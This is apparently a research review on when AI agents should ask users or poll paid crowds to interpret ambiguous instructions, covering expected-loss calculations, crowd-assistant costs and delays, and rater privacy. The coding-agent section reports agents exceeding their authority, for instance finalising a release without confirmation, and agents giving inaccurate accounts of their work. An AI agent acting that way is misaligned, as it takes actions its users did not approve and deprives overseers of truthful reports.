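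If the agent already has a reliable estimate that 80% of users mean this week, it books this week's Friday, with an expected loss of 40 dollars. A poll would only confirm the estimate, so it is worth nothing, but the user's answer is still worth 40 dollars. This is probably common, since a language model is trained on a great deal of ordinary usage and can often predict what most people mean by a phrase. A crowd is useful when the model is uncertain which reading is most common.

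When both the user and the crowd are available, the user is the better source unless asking her costs over 40 dollars more than the poll, which is rare if she can answer with one click. There is little point in polling first and then asking her anyway, because her answer would settle the matter without the poll.

Real polls are small, but the first few raters provide most of the value. Suppose each rater votes for the day he would mean if he gave the instruction, so that 80% of raters choose the common reading. One rater's vote is then worth 36 dollars, the majority vote of three raters about 48 and that of nine about 58. The last six raters together add only about 10 dollars, which may not cover their wages.

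### An absent user and a dangerous mistake

Now suppose the user is on a flight and the offer for the room expires tonight, so waiting for her means losing the room. If the poll costs less than 60 dollars and losing the room would cost more than 40 dollars plus the price of the poll, the agent should ask the crowd. The method suits this case because both mistakes are expensive, neither can be undone, and the agent doesn't know how most people would read the instruction.

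The shared folder is a much worse case, because one mistake does far more harm than the other. The table below gives invented losses in minutes of the team's time. If the agent sorts the files when the user wanted the duplicates deleted, she has to find the duplicates again in the new subfolders. If it permanently deletes them when she wanted sorting, a colleague may have to rewrite two hours' worth of comments. The agent could also move the apparent duplicates into a subfolder, which somebody can reverse in a few minutes, or wait until she lands while the team puts up with the mess.

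| Action | Loss if she wanted sorting | Loss if she wanted deletion | Expected loss, even odds | Expected loss, 90% deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sort the files | 0 | 6 | 3.0 | 5.4 |
| Delete the duplicates | 120 | 0 | 60.0 | 12.0 |
| Move them to a subfolder | 3 | 1 | 2.0 | 1.2 |
| Wait for her answer | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 4.0 |

Even if the raters convince the agent that 90% of users in this position want deletion, deleting still has the highest expected loss of the four options. It would beat sorting only if the probability that the user wants deletion were above about 95%, and beat moving the files only if it were above about 99%. Nine votes can hardly justify that much confidence.

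The vote may still affect what the agent does. If the agent can't move the files, perhaps because other documents link to them, sorting is the best choice at even odds. After a 90% vote for deletion, the best choice is to wait until the user can confirm it, because sorting is probably wrong and deleting is still too dangerous.

With the same losses, a poll can be a waste of time. Suppose again that the split is 80 to 20 one way or the other. If the agent can only sort or delete the files, it will sort them whatever the result, so the poll saves nothing. If it can also move them, it will sort them after a poll that favours sorting and move them after one that favours deletion. The poll then cuts the expected loss from 2.0 minutes to 1.3, saving 42 seconds, but nine raters who spend half a minute each use four and a half minutes of human time.

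These results depend on the estimated losses, which an agent could get badly wrong. But moving the files is a good choice over a wide range of estimates, because its worst outcome is mild. An agent that is unsure of the stakes therefore has another reason to prefer reversible steps.

### From asking about doubt to asking about value

An earlier paper, *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023), proposed that a model decide when to ask by estimating how much a clarification would improve its performance. This differs from estimating how likely the model is to be wrong. For example, a model that has no information about a singer will be wrong about her awards even if the user clarifies the question.

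To test this, they let each system ask about only a fixed share of the inputs, such as 10%, so it had to choose those where an answer would help most. Their own method, INTENT-SIM, has the model write a clarifying question and simulate ten replies, then groups the replies by meaning and computes their entropy. For a question about how many Grammy Awards Whitney Houston "has", 80% of the simulated users meant awards won and 20% meant nominations.

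The models were GPT-3 and versions of Llama 2, so the results are mostly of historical interest. In the best case, asking about 10% of the inputs produced 24% of the improvement that would come from asking about all of them. In other cases it produced close to 10%, which is what choosing inputs at random would give. A company that could afford to poll raters about only some of its instructions would also have to rank them to decide which to ask about.

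Another of their results directly supports the expected-loss rule. When GPT-3 answered ambiguous questions, clarification raised its score by 18 points if every reading counted equally, but by only 10 points if the readings were weighted by how often people meant them. The weighted gain was smaller because people mostly meant the reading that the model would have guessed without asking.

Zhang and Choi's score still leaves out the stakes. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, include them by having a language model estimate the probabilities in the rule and simulate the answers to each question it might ask. Their tests included a guessing game worth 1 point for naming the right animal and a diagnosis task worth 10 for naming the right disease. An agent with a fixed confidence threshold treats a 70% guess the same in both, so someone has to tune the threshold for each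 task. The agent that calculated the value of each question needed no tuning and matched or beat the best tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty for asking.

#### How REVOIR decides

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues developed the idea further in an algorithm called REVOIR, short for Rational Enquiry via Value-of-Information Reasoning. In their question-answering test it works as follows:

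1. A language model proposes five guesses at what the user meant and scores how well each fits the conversation.
2. It writes five clarifying questions. For each one it simulates the answer of a user who holds each of the guesses.
3. After every simulated answer it updates its beliefs, drafts a response and estimates how well that response would serve the user.
4. It subtracts the cost of the messages and asks the best question only if doing so beats responding at once.

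The penalty for a message depends on its length. The user sets the number of words she is willing to read and write per message, and messages within that limit carry no penalty.

The questions came from CondAmbigQA, a dataset of 2,000 ambiguous queries with several possible intentions each. A second model played the user and a third party's rubric, applied by a language model, graded the final answer from 0 to 1. These are results for the small model Llama-3.1-8B when the agent's first answer was final:

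| Method | Questions asked | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 0 | 0.495 |
| Ask until entropy is low | 3.9 | 0.522 |
| Ask for the most information, best setting | 5.3 | 0.540 |
| ReAct (alternate reasoning and acting) | 3.8 | 0.541 |
| REVOIR, smallest word budget | 1.9 | 0.537 |
| REVOIR, best setting | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| ReAct, best of 20 samples | 5.6 | 0.564 |
| ReAct, given the correct answer | 0 | 0.619 |

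REVOIR's main advantage is that it needs fewer questions. With about two questions per query, it closed a third of the gap between answering directly and knowing the correct answer. Nearly four more questions closed only another eighth of the gap. Drawing 20 samples from ReAct gave better answers than REVOIR but used more computing.

The information-seeking version differs from REVOIR only in its aim, so comparing the two is the most relevant to the expected-loss rule. The information-seeking version kept asking questions, up to nine per query, as long as the answers reduced its uncertainty, even when they no longer improved its response. Information gain can still be a useful substitute for value. The clarifier that Deng and colleagues trained on information gain raised success by 3.7% across five agents and added an average of 0.3 steps.

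In another version of the test, the user could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Only REVOIR needed fewer clarifications in this version, counting both questions and corrections. At its best setting it needed 3.6, compared with 6.9 for the information-seeking version, which scored slightly higher (0.58 against 0.57). If a correction is easy to make, acting first is often the quickest way to find out what the user wants. The same reasoning favours the reversible step in the folder.

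REVOIR also did well on ADAPT, a simulated household where an agent prepares meals for people with unstated preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users' preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56 to 59% of their unstated preferences. A model trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an agent that always asked by about six points, so the number of questions isn't all that matters.

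Letting a model think for longer did not have the same effect. With GPT-5.4-mini, ReAct asked very few questions when reasoning effort was set above "low". Nguyen-Hien and colleagues suggest that the model uses the extra reasoning to compose a better answer rather than to consider whether to ask.

All of these users were simulated. Human annotators agreed with the simulated user in 72 of 89 decisions about whether to accept an answer, which is reasonable but doesn't show that the simulation works for unusual users. In *SWE-WhatIf* (2026), 16 programmers read replies a model had written for them in replays of their own sessions. They marked about half as sounding like them, and 10 to 15% as not like them at all. REVOIR also looks only one step ahead, so it may undervalue a question whose main use is to lead to a better one.

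Nobody appears to have adapted REVOIR to a crowd. REVOIR simulates an answerer who knows what the user meant, but an agent polling a crowd has to simulate raters who know only how they would use the words themselves. In the meeting-room example, simulating raters who knew what the user meant would make the poll look worth 100 dollars instead of 60.

### How often deployed agents ask

The best evidence about working agents comes from programming, where users are usually at the keyboard. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, which asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. But only 13% of the times it stopped were to clarify a vague or incomplete request. It stopped more often to offer a choice between approaches (35%) or to get test results and other diagnostic information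 (21%). Claude itself sorted the stops into these categories, and it may sometimes have offered a choice between approaches because it was unsure what the user meant.

Independent figures are lower. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who had agreed to publish them. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5 to 5.2%. Anthropic, by contrast, had found that Claude asked more often than users interrupted. The results may differ because people who publish their sessions are hardly typical users, or because the two studies identified questions differently.

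Users in *SWE-chat* also objected to the agent's work after about 46% of prompts. Some of these objections were reports of broken code, which no clarification would have prevented, so not all of them show that the agent should have asked a question.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 20,574 sessions, including an earlier batch from *SWE-chat*, and found 16,118 episodes in which a programmer visibly corrected or resisted the agent. The agent had misread what the programmer wanted in 27% of these episodes, and in 44% of the misreadings the request had left out something important. One agent, for example, took "pagination" to mean a page that keeps scrolling, when the programmer wanted numbered pages.

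About 90.5% of all the episodes led only to wasted effort and lost trust, and 8.4% did damage that was easy to reverse. Eleven episodes, or 0.07%, did damage that was hard to reverse, mostly when an agent exceeded its authority, for instance by finalising a release without confirmation. The severity labels were the least reliable in the study, matching the experts' judgement only 64% of the time, but the rarity of hard-to-reverse damage fits Anthropic's estimate that 0.8% of agents' actions on its public platform are irreversible.

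So for most coding work, the rule favours acting and accepting a correction, but only if someone is there to correct the agent. In 91% of the episodes with a visible resolution, the agent fixed the problem only after the programmer objected. Tang and colleagues point out that this protection weakens when agents work in the background. That is also when a crowd would be most useful.

There is less evidence on how people feel about being asked. Tang and colleagues found agents that ignored explicit requests to stop asking for confirmation, so some users do find the questions a nuisance. Anthropic found that new users let Claude Code act without approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. They seem to prefer watching and interrupting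 when needed over approving each action, though approving an action is different from explaining what they meant.

Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, has reduced interruptions with its Auto-review mode. When a classifier blocks an action, the classifier first returns the reason to the agent, which can often find a narrower or safer action. The company says only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user. The folder agent could similarly look for a reversible version of an action before it consults anybody.

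### Acting on a consensus

Suppose seven of nine raters take "clean this up" to mean deleting exact copies, and the storage program keeps deleted files in a bin. The files are easy to recover, so the expected loss from deleting them is low and the agent can reasonably go ahead.

The agent should still preview the changes and check them against what the raters judged. If they voted on nine exact copies and the preview lists fourteen files, five of which only have similar names, the vote covers only the nine copies. A user who is present can check the preview herself. The AI Agent Index's *Claude Code* entry describes a planning mode, requests for permission before the agent edits files or runs commands, and a way to pause or stop it at any time. None of these helps a user who is asleep or on a plane, so the agent has to check the preview itself or leave it for a colleague.

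The undo has to last longer than the user's absence. A bin that empties after 24 hours doesn't protect somebody who returns after three days. The undo should also reverse the whole job at once. Tang and colleagues found that programmers were most likely to take over when an agent had done more than they asked, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing what to roll back. Even with a good undo, reversing the change gets harder as colleagues add files and links to the changed folder, which is a reason to report the change to them promptly as well.

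The agent's report to the user should include the raters' vote, along with how the agent interpreted the instruction and what it changed. For example, the agent could write, "I took 'clean this up' to mean deleting exact copies, as seven of nine outside raters did. Nine files are in the bin until 30 November." The agent should list the changes from the system's log rather than from its plan, because agents often misreport their work. Tang and colleagues found inaccurate reports in 23% of the episodes they studied.

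Finally, the agent should keep checking for evidence against its reading while it works. Suppose that after the vote it is 90% sure the user wants deletion, and then it finds a note from the user in the folder: "Keep every version until the client signs." If such a note is twenty times as likely from a user who wants sorting as from one who wants deletion, the odds of 9 to 1 for deletion become 20 to 9 against it, and its probability falls to 31%. The raters never saw the note, so their agreement is no reason to continue. The agent should stop, restore the files it has already moved and choose again. Given the losses in the earlier table, sorting is now the best choice, with an expected loss of 1.9 minutes.

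## Cost and delay in assistants run by crowds

A poll is worth taking only if raters answer quickly and cheaply enough. The best evidence on speed and price comes from assistants that researchers ran with paid workers between about 2010 and 2017, when software understood ordinary language poorly and people had to do what it couldn't. A current agent would need people only for the vote, so the old prices and delays need some adjustment before they can be applied to it.

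VizWiz, one of the few such systems to last outside the laboratory, lets blind people ask strangers questions about what is in front of them. *Is there anything else I can help you with?* (Huang, Lasecki and colleagues, 2016) reports that it had answered more than 100,000 questions. To keep costs down, its makers accepted slower replies, collected fewer answers per question, and relied on users to judge whether an answer was plausible. A single unchecked answer from a system of this kind took 56 seconds on average, according to *Crowds in Two Seconds* (Bernstein, Brandt and colleagues, 2011). Relying on users to check answers works only if they are available to reject bad ones, so if a user is on a plane, the agent has to pay for the checking as well.

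### Chorus

Chorus was a general assistant that people messaged through Google Hangouts, and workers from Mechanical Turk wrote its replies. At least a decade ago, its software was already hiring these workers automatically, posting a task with places for ten of them whenever a user started a conversation.

Any worker could propose a message or back somebody else's, and the software sent a message once 40% of the workers present had backed it. When only one or two workers had arrived, the software sent their messages without anybody else's agreement, which kept replies quick but occasionally let a malicious worker's message reach the user. Workers could also read the user's earlier conversations and facts that other workers had noted on a shared board.

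Huang and colleagues opened Chorus to the public in May 2016. In the first month, 59 unpaid volunteers held 320 conversations with it about anything they liked. The average conversation lasted about eleven minutes, with eight messages from the user and eighteen from the crowd. Only about two proposed messages per conversation failed to get enough votes.

The first reply took 72 seconds on average. A quarter of conversations got one within 30 seconds, 60% within a minute and 88% within two minutes, but several users waited more than five minutes. These figures leave out the first week, because workers take up tasks faster once they know and trust whoever posts them. They also measure only the time to the first message, which could be one worker's unchecked reply, so collecting five independent votes would have taken longer.

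Each posted task cost $5.05 on average, including Mechanical Turk's 40% fee. A fixed $2.80 covered ten places at 20 cents each plus the fee, and the rest was bonuses for proposing messages, voting and waiting. Huang and colleagues put the cost of the service at $28.90 a day, but that covers only the fixed part. If the average held for all 320 conversations, the full bill was about $1,600, or $52 a day. They later changed the number of workers and the rewards, which cut the cost to $2.29 per session and slowed the first reply to 110 seconds.

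An eleven-minute session takes far more work than one vote on a list of readings. The crowd's eighteen messages cost $5.05, or about 28 cents each, and the price per message is probably the better guide to the cost of a small judgement made by a few people.

#### Requests on which workers could not agree

Workers had trouble reaching a consensus on four kinds of request:

- questions about the assistant's identity or personality
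- subjective questions
- questions about the workers themselves
- requests to perform an action

When users asked where Chorus was, one group of workers replied that it was in the United Kingdom and another that it was in Florida. A user who asked who should be the Democratic nominee for president got two replies for Bernie Sanders and one for Hillary Clinton, all from what looked like a single assistant. This can happen because two incompatible messages can both pass a 40% threshold. Contradictory replies are merely odd in a conversation, but an agent working on a folder can't both delete the duplicates and keep them.

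The subjective questions are the most relevant to "clean this up". Each worker knew his own opinion of the candidates, but there was no correct answer that a vote could identify. Raters are in much the same position if they are asked what they would want for themselves. If they disagree, it shows only that people like their folders arranged differently.

Requests for action failed instead because workers lacked information that only the user had. Workers understood what it meant to reserve a table, and in one conversation they offered to do it and asked for the time and the number of guests. Users rarely supplied such details, perhaps because they were only exploring what Chorus could do.

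Workers also disagreed about when a conversation was over, so several would ask the same user whether she needed anything else. One user, who had been asking what to eat after dental surgery, replied, "Why keep asking?" An agent that lets raters send questions to the user should merge similar questions first, or the user may get the same question from several raters.

### Paying people to wait

Much of the delay in a system like Chorus comes from finding workers. A retainer pool avoids this by paying people to wait. In the design that Bernstein and colleagues tested on Mechanical Turk, a worker accepts a task, reads the instructions and an example, and leaves the browser tab open while doing other work. When a request arrives, an alert appears and a chime sounds. If nothing arrives before the waiting period ends, the worker does an old task instead. Workers usually earned half a cent to one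 cent a minute for waiting.

When the wait was under ten minutes, 46 to 61% of workers dismissed the alert within two seconds, and 69 to 84% within three. Longer waits worked less well, and only about half of the workers finished the task after a half-hour wait. A three-cent bonus for reacting within two seconds largely made up for this, raising the share who reacted in time from 25 to 61% in a ten-minute pool.

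Since some people respond late or never, the pool has to be larger than the crowd. The number to keep waiting is

r = w / P(arrive within t),

where w is the number of workers needed and t is the longest acceptable delay. For five workers within three seconds, Bernstein and colleagues calculated that eight should wait. At half a cent a minute, each costs 30 cents an hour, so the pool of eight costs $2.40 an hour.

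A|B, in which a user takes two pictures, for instance of two sweaters, and asks a crowd which is better, is similar to a vote on what an instruction means. With eight people waiting, five votes came back in five to seven seconds. People can compare sweaters at a glance, but a rater who gets "clean this up" has to read the instruction, a description of the folder and three or four possible interpretations. Most of the delay would therefore come from reading rather than recruiting.

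Another of their systems, Adrenaline, shows that working faster can lower quality. It was a camera that recorded a ten-second film and had workers find the best moment in it. As soon as a third of the workers had lingered in the same quarter of the film for two seconds, the software cut the rest, and it repeated this until one frame remained. The median time to a photo was 11.6 seconds. A slower procedure, in which some workers picked frames and others voted on them, took 41.9 seconds and cost 53 cents instead of 22. The people who had made the films rated the slower procedure's photos 6.6 out of 9 on average and the faster one's 5.8, though the ratings varied a lot. The software sometimes registered agreement before workers had looked through the film.

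A vote with a fixed threshold can save time more safely. If seven of nine raters must agree and the first seven choose the same reading, the last two can't change the result, so the agent doesn't need to wait for them.

#### What a pool costs around the clock

A pool is cheap by the hour but has to run all day if requests can come at any time. For Chorus, Huang and colleagues worked out the price of keeping ten people waiting at 20 cents per half hour, or $0.40 an hour, with a 20% fee:

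10 workers × 24 hours × $0.40 × 1.2 = $115.20 a day.

Paying workers to wait would have cost Chorus roughly $3,500 a month. With about ten conversations a day, that would have added about $11 to each, more than twice what a conversation cost without it. Chorus used a lighter version instead. If a conversation ended before all ten places in its task were taken, the remaining places became a 30-minute pool of workers waiting for the next user.

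The estimate depends heavily on the pay. On a platform with a minimum of $8 an hour and a fee of one third, ten people would cost 10 × 24 × $8 × 1.33, or about $2,560 a day. At $15 an hour, which freelance schedulers earned in another project of the time, and with the old 20% fee, they would cost $4,320. A full wage for waiting is arguably too much if people can do other paid work meanwhile, as Bernstein's team intended, but it is reasonable if they must stay alert and turn down other jobs. Huang and colleagues held that a requester should pay for waiting even when no task arrives, since the worker has promised to respond within 20 seconds.

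Only a service with steady traffic can afford to keep a pool of workers waiting, but such a service may run out of workers. In 2011, Bernstein and colleagues could readily keep only 8 to 15 people waiting, and they expected thousands of users to exhaust the supply, at least until higher wages attracted more workers. *Analytic Methods for Optimizing Realtime Crowdsourcing* (2012) describes the fast systems of that period as largely prototypes, which showed that speed was possible but not how to provide it at scale.

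### Letting software do part of the work

*Evorus* (Huang, Chang and Bigham, 2018), the successor to Chorus, was designed to gradually reduce the crowd's share of the work. Chatbots proposed replies alongside the workers, and a trained model cast some of the votes. One of the chatbots reused replies from old conversations. Over the whole deployment, 80 people held 281 conversations.

The savings come from comparing its first phase, which had 34 users and 113 conversations, with a later period when people did everything. In the first phase, software supplied 12.44% of the replies. Accepted messages averaged 1.06 human votes, compared with 1.23 in the later period, and cost 14.2 cents each instead of 21.1, a saving of 32.76%. The two periods had different conversations and partly different users, so automation may not explain all of the difference.

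Evorus kept the 40% threshold, but few workers were available to check each message. On average, 3.56 workers were active when one of them proposed a message, and for 22% of messages there were fewer than three. Workers automatically voted for their own proposals, so in a group of three to five, a proposal needed only one other vote to reach the threshold.

A chatbot called Filler Bot was a severe test of this checking because it picked one of 13 stock phrases, such as "Thanks", at random, regardless of the conversation. Workers accepted 41.67% of its messages, more than for any other chatbot in that phase, compared with 72.04% of the messages that people wrote. Many stock phrases fit almost any conversation, just as a vague reading like "tidy the folder" would fit almost any ballot on what an instruction means.

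The model that voted was good at recognising messages the crowd would accept and poor at spotting the others. In tests on old data it identified 98% of the accepted messages but only 13% of the rejected ones, so the researchers let it vote for messages but never against them. They set its confidence threshold by counting reward points, which Evorus converted into workers' pay. A correct automatic vote saved 600 points, because no person had to cast it. A mistaken one sent a bad message to the user 69% of the time, and each such message paid out about 1,285 points to the people who had proposed and backed it, for an expected loss of 889. An automatic vote therefore pays if

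600 × p > 889 × (1 − p),

where p is the probability that the crowd would have accepted the message. This gives p above about 0.60. The researchers' own estimate of the best threshold was 0.65, and they used 0.7.

This calculation counts what a mistake costs in wages but not the harm to the user. That is tolerable for a silly chat reply, which the user can ignore. But if the assistant permanently deleted files in the folder by mistake, the harm to the team would be many times the raters' pay, and a threshold chosen to save wages would be far too low.

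Conversation quality held up reasonably well with automation. Outside raters scored 54 conversations with automated replies and 46 without on a five-point scale. Satisfaction and comfort were each 0.1 higher with automation, while clarity was 0.30 lower and responsiveness 0.36 lower. Huang and colleagues conclude that automation did not make conversations worse, which seems a little generous given the lower scores for clarity and responsiveness.

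### Turning loose requests into commands

The crowds in Chorus and Evorus produced conversation. An agent needs something closer to a command, with each slot filled in, and two other systems had people produce commands of that kind.

*Guardian* (Huang, Lasecki and Bigham, 2015) gives the example of someone asking whether it will be hot this weekend in the Big Easy. To look this up, a program has to interpret "hot" as a question about temperature, work out which dates "this weekend" covers, and identify the Big Easy as New Orleans. Guardian had ten workers fill in such values for existing web services. Each worker typed an answer without seeing the others', and the software accepted a value when answers matched. If none matched before a time limit, it took the first answer it had received, so the value could be one worker's guess.

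The researchers tested it in 30 scripted conversations about restaurants, films and the weather. Users got what they needed in 97% of them. The average time from the user's first words to a result from the web service was 25 seconds for films, 62 for restaurants and 71 for the weather.

The structured commands did less well. The film service returned useful data in only 60% of trials, and in the rest the workers found the answer themselves and told the user. In one weather conversation, the workers never agreed on a value for the location, even though the user kept repeating a postcode. One worker suggested looking outside, and another eventually posted a link to a forecast. Raters who only vote on what an agent should do cannot make up for a failed command in this way, because they cannot answer the user directly.

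Slow agreement can also cause needless questions. One user asked for a Chinese restaurant in Pittsburgh. The workers quickly agreed on "Chinese" but hadn't yet agreed on the city, so the software asked where the user was, and he had to say "Pittsburgh" again.

#### Scheduling by email

Calendar.help, which Microsoft Research ran as a real service for months, relied on staff instead of a crowd. A user copied an assistant called Cal into an email such as "can we get together sometime next week", and Cal arranged the meeting. *Calendar.help* (Cranshaw, Elwany and colleagues, 2017) describes three levels of work. Software handled what it could. A worker answered each remaining small question, such as whether an email concerned a new meeting or an existing one, and could click "I can't answer" to send it to the next level. Someone with scheduling experience took over any request that didn't fit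 this process. Workers were paid hourly, worked in shifts, and had signed non-disclosure agreements. Each question needed only one person's answer, without a vote.

In the last field study, 178 people made 1,894 requests, of which 1,626 ended in a meeting. The small questions were enough for 39% of requests, which took an average of 2.6 minutes of work each. The other 61% needed the third level and took an average of 19.3 minutes. The average request therefore used almost 13 minutes of staff time, or about $3.20 at $15 an hour. One user estimated that Cal saved her three to five minutes per meeting. If she was typical, the staff spent several minutes for every minute they saved a user, which makes sense only if the user's time is worth much more than theirs or if software gradually takes over their work.

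The most common reasons for calling in an expert were multiple or unexpected replies from an invitee (32%), no time that suited everybody (27%) and no reply at all (26%). Workers rarely called one in because they couldn't tell who should attend (2%). Working out what the user meant was apparently easier than the rest of the job once somebody had split it into precise questions. This may not hold for folders, because meetings are more uniform and staff who only schedule meetings learn their conventions.

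Software of the time did much worse. Simple rules applied to 994 requests found the right duration for 62% and the right time for 39%. A current language model would surely do better, and an agent should now answer alone most of the small questions that Calendar.help paid people to answer. Raters would get fewer but harder questions, so the 2.6 minutes per request may be a poor guide to how long each would take.

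### The price of one "clean this up"

Suppose the agent asks five raters about the shared folder and each needs a minute to read the description, compare the readings and vote. The price is

5 × (1/60 hour) × hourly pay × (1 + fee).

Five raters working for a minute each cost $1.50 in total at $15 an hour with a 20% fee, or 89 cents at $8 an hour with a fee of one third. In 2011 the people who voted on Adrenaline's photos cost about 4 cents each including bonuses, so five would have cost around 20 cents, but they had less to read and were paid less.

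The fee rate can also depend on the number of raters. In 2016 Mechanical Turk charged 20% on tasks with fewer than ten raters and 40% on tasks with ten or more. For one minute of work each at $15 an hour, nine raters would cost $2.70 and ten would cost $3.50. The tenth rater would therefore add $0.80 to the total, compared with $0.30 for each of the first nine.

Spending $1.50 on a poll about a single folder is too much if the poll saves the team only 42 seconds, as in the earlier example. The same amount is trivial for the non-refundable meeting room, where a good poll was worth nearly $60. For the overnight job with forty folders, raters would cost $60 a night, or about $1,800 a month, if every folder needed its own vote. The agent could reduce this cost by grouping folders for which the instruction has the same plausible readings and polling once per group.

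Keeping a pool of people waiting makes each poll far more expensive unless the pool is busy. Eight people at $15 an hour, plus a 20% fee, cost $144 an hour. That is $14.40 per poll at ten polls an hour, but $144 at one. At the 2011 rate for waiting, the pool would add only 24 cents per poll at ten polls an hour. The cost of a fast crowd therefore depends mostly on how much people will accept to wait.

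### How long the agent would wait

The slowest option is to recruit five raters only when the question comes up. In the Adrenaline tests, workers who hadn't taken part before arrived a median of 49 seconds apart, even though the software kept reposting the task to keep it near the top of the list. At that pace, five raters would take about four minutes to arrive, plus a minute for the last one to vote. Arrivals came in bursts, and Chorus occasionally had to wait 20 to 30 minutes for Mechanical Turk, so an agent can't count on having all five votes within five minutes.

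A user at the keyboard would usually reply faster than a crowd. Huang and colleagues cite an average reply time of 24 seconds in instant messaging. The table compares the options, assuming pay of $15 an hour and a 20% fee.

| Who answers | Rough delay | Price per question |
|---|---|---|
| The user, in a chat window | 24 seconds | a moment of her attention |
| Five raters from a waiting pool | 1 minute | $14.40 with ten polls an hour |
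| Five raters recruited on demand | 5 minutes | $1.50 |
| The user, by email | hours, or no answer | a moment of her attention |

The pessimistic entry for questions sent by email is justified. In Calendar.help, invitees never answered 14% of requests, despite automatic reminders and personal follow-ups. A user has more reason to answer her own agent than a stranger's scheduling assistant, but she may still miss the message or read it after the folder was due.

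Whether a five-minute wait for a poll matters depends on the job. If sorting the files takes the agent two minutes and the user is watching, the poll more than triples her wait. If she left at six in the evening and the team needs the folder at eight the next morning, even a half-hour delay on Mechanical Turk does no harm. While the raters vote, the agent can compare files to find exact copies and prepare a preview for each reading of the instruction, since neither task changes the folder. For a job with forty folders, it can send out all the polls at once and start with the folders whose instructions are clear.

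When the user can't be reached, the slow, cheap kind of poll is therefore usually fast enough. A standing pool would help when the user is absent and the deadline is a few minutes away, such as when an offer is about to expire. Few individual users would face this situation often enough to justify paying people to wait, though a company that served many users might.

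## Privacy, dishonest raters and manipulation

Even a cheap, quick poll shows part of the user's work to strangers. Raters need context to judge what "clean this up" means, and in a shared folder most of that context is private, including client names and colleagues' comments on each other's drafts.

### What reviewers have seen

Companies already pay contractors to read people's conversations with AI assistants. Four contract workers who reviewed conversations with Meta's chatbots told Business Insider that they had seen real names, phone numbers, email addresses and explicit photos (Smith, 2025, *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*). They said unredacted personal data was more common in Meta's projects than in similar work for other clients. One worker estimated that nearly 70% of the chats contained identifying information, according to The Hans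 India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data*.

Users had volunteered much of this, but in some cases Meta had also supplied a user's name, location and hobbies, reportedly to help the chatbot give more personal answers. An agent that describes a user to raters faces the same trade-off, because details that improve the raters' judgement also help identify the user. Meta replied that it limits what contractors see, but lets them see certain personal information when they work on personalisation projects. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) classifies the case as an AI incident because it counts the exposure itself as harm.

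In February 2026, workers at Sama, an outsourcing company in Nairobi, told two Swedish newspapers that they had labelled footage from Meta's smart glasses that showed people undressing, using the toilet and having sex. The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract with the people who saw what its glasses* reports that the British data protection regulator then asked Meta for information and that its Kenyan counterpart announced an investigation.

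Accounts differ on whether the owners of the glasses had agreed to this. Fortune (2026) reports that the footage came from users who had opted into sharing data for AI training, while The Decoder's *Meta sends private AI glasses footage to Kenya with few safeguards* reports that users can't turn the processing off. Bystanders had even less say. *‘Feeding the beast’* (Hong, 2026) describes an amended complaint of 31 August 2026 in which the plaintiffs argue that a bystander who agrees to be recorded has not agreed to let people overseas inspect the recording. Meta disputes the allegations, and no court has ruled on them.

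A user who lets raters see a shared folder also makes that choice for other people whose information is in it, such as colleagues who commented on the drafts or a client whose figures are in the charts.

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires a legal basis for any use of personal data, such as consent or a company's "legitimate interest". The privacy organisation noyb has filed 11 complaints against Meta for training AI on personal data under legitimate interest instead of asking for explicit consent. A company that ran the crowd method could argue that it uses the data for a job the user requested, which seems a better ground than training. But users don't expect nine people to read an instruction they type into software.

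The agent has to get consent early, because asking raters is most useful when the user can't be reached. When she first connects a folder, the agent could ask what raters may see: nothing, file types and counts, file names, or contents. It should also show her a sample of the text raters would get, since few people can judge a setting called "human review" without one. Many users will probably choose "nothing", and the agent will then have to guess or take a reversible step.

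### What redaction does to a vote

Suppose the folder contains three documents called "Redundancy plan v4", "Redundancy plan v4 (1)" and "Redundancy plan v4 with Priya's comments". The agent can describe them to raters in several ways.

| What raters see | What they can tell about the files | What they learn about the team |
|---|---|---|
| Names and contents | which comments exist only once, and perhaps who still needs them | who may lose their job |
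| Names | two are probably copies, and the third has comments | somebody is planning redundancies |
| Coded names ("Plan A v4", "Plan A v4 (1)", "Plan A v4 with Person 1's comments") | much the same | somebody commented on a plan |
| Types and counts ("three documents, two of them identical") | one is a spare copy | almost nothing |
| The instruction alone | nothing | nothing |

Coded names seem to be the best compromise, because they hide what the files are about but keep the relations between them. However, they also hide some of the stakes. A rater who knows that the documents concern staff redundancies may suspect that the company has to keep old versions, and so hesitate to choose deletion.

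No study appears to have measured how much redaction lowers raters' accuracy, but a hypothetical example shows how it could affect the vote. Suppose each of nine raters picks the intended reading 80% of the time when shown file names and 60% of the time when shown only types and counts. If seven must agree and their errors are independent, they settle on the right reading 74% of the time with names and 23% of the time without. Without names, they settle on a wrong reading 2.5% of the time, so the agent usually pays for nine votes and gets no answer.

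The result is worse if redaction removes a clue that every rater needed. The chart name "Delete after Friday" is strong evidence for reading B (deletion), but if the agent shows it as "File 12", the raters may all choose sorting and look very sure.

The agent could also replace private material with facts that a program computes from it. It might tell raters that nine files are exact copies and that two similar drafts contain comments found nowhere else. Raters could then see that a broad deletion would destroy those comments, without reading anything people wrote. However, the agent has to work out which facts matter, and an agent that can do this well needs raters less.

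Automatic redaction also makes mistakes. Meta told Fortune that it filters the data from its glasses to help remove identifying information, but workers said the automatic face blurring was unreliable, according to The Decoder. Names in text are probably easier to remove than faces in video, but a program could easily delete a name and leave a phrase that still identifies the person, such as "the only partner in the Leeds office".

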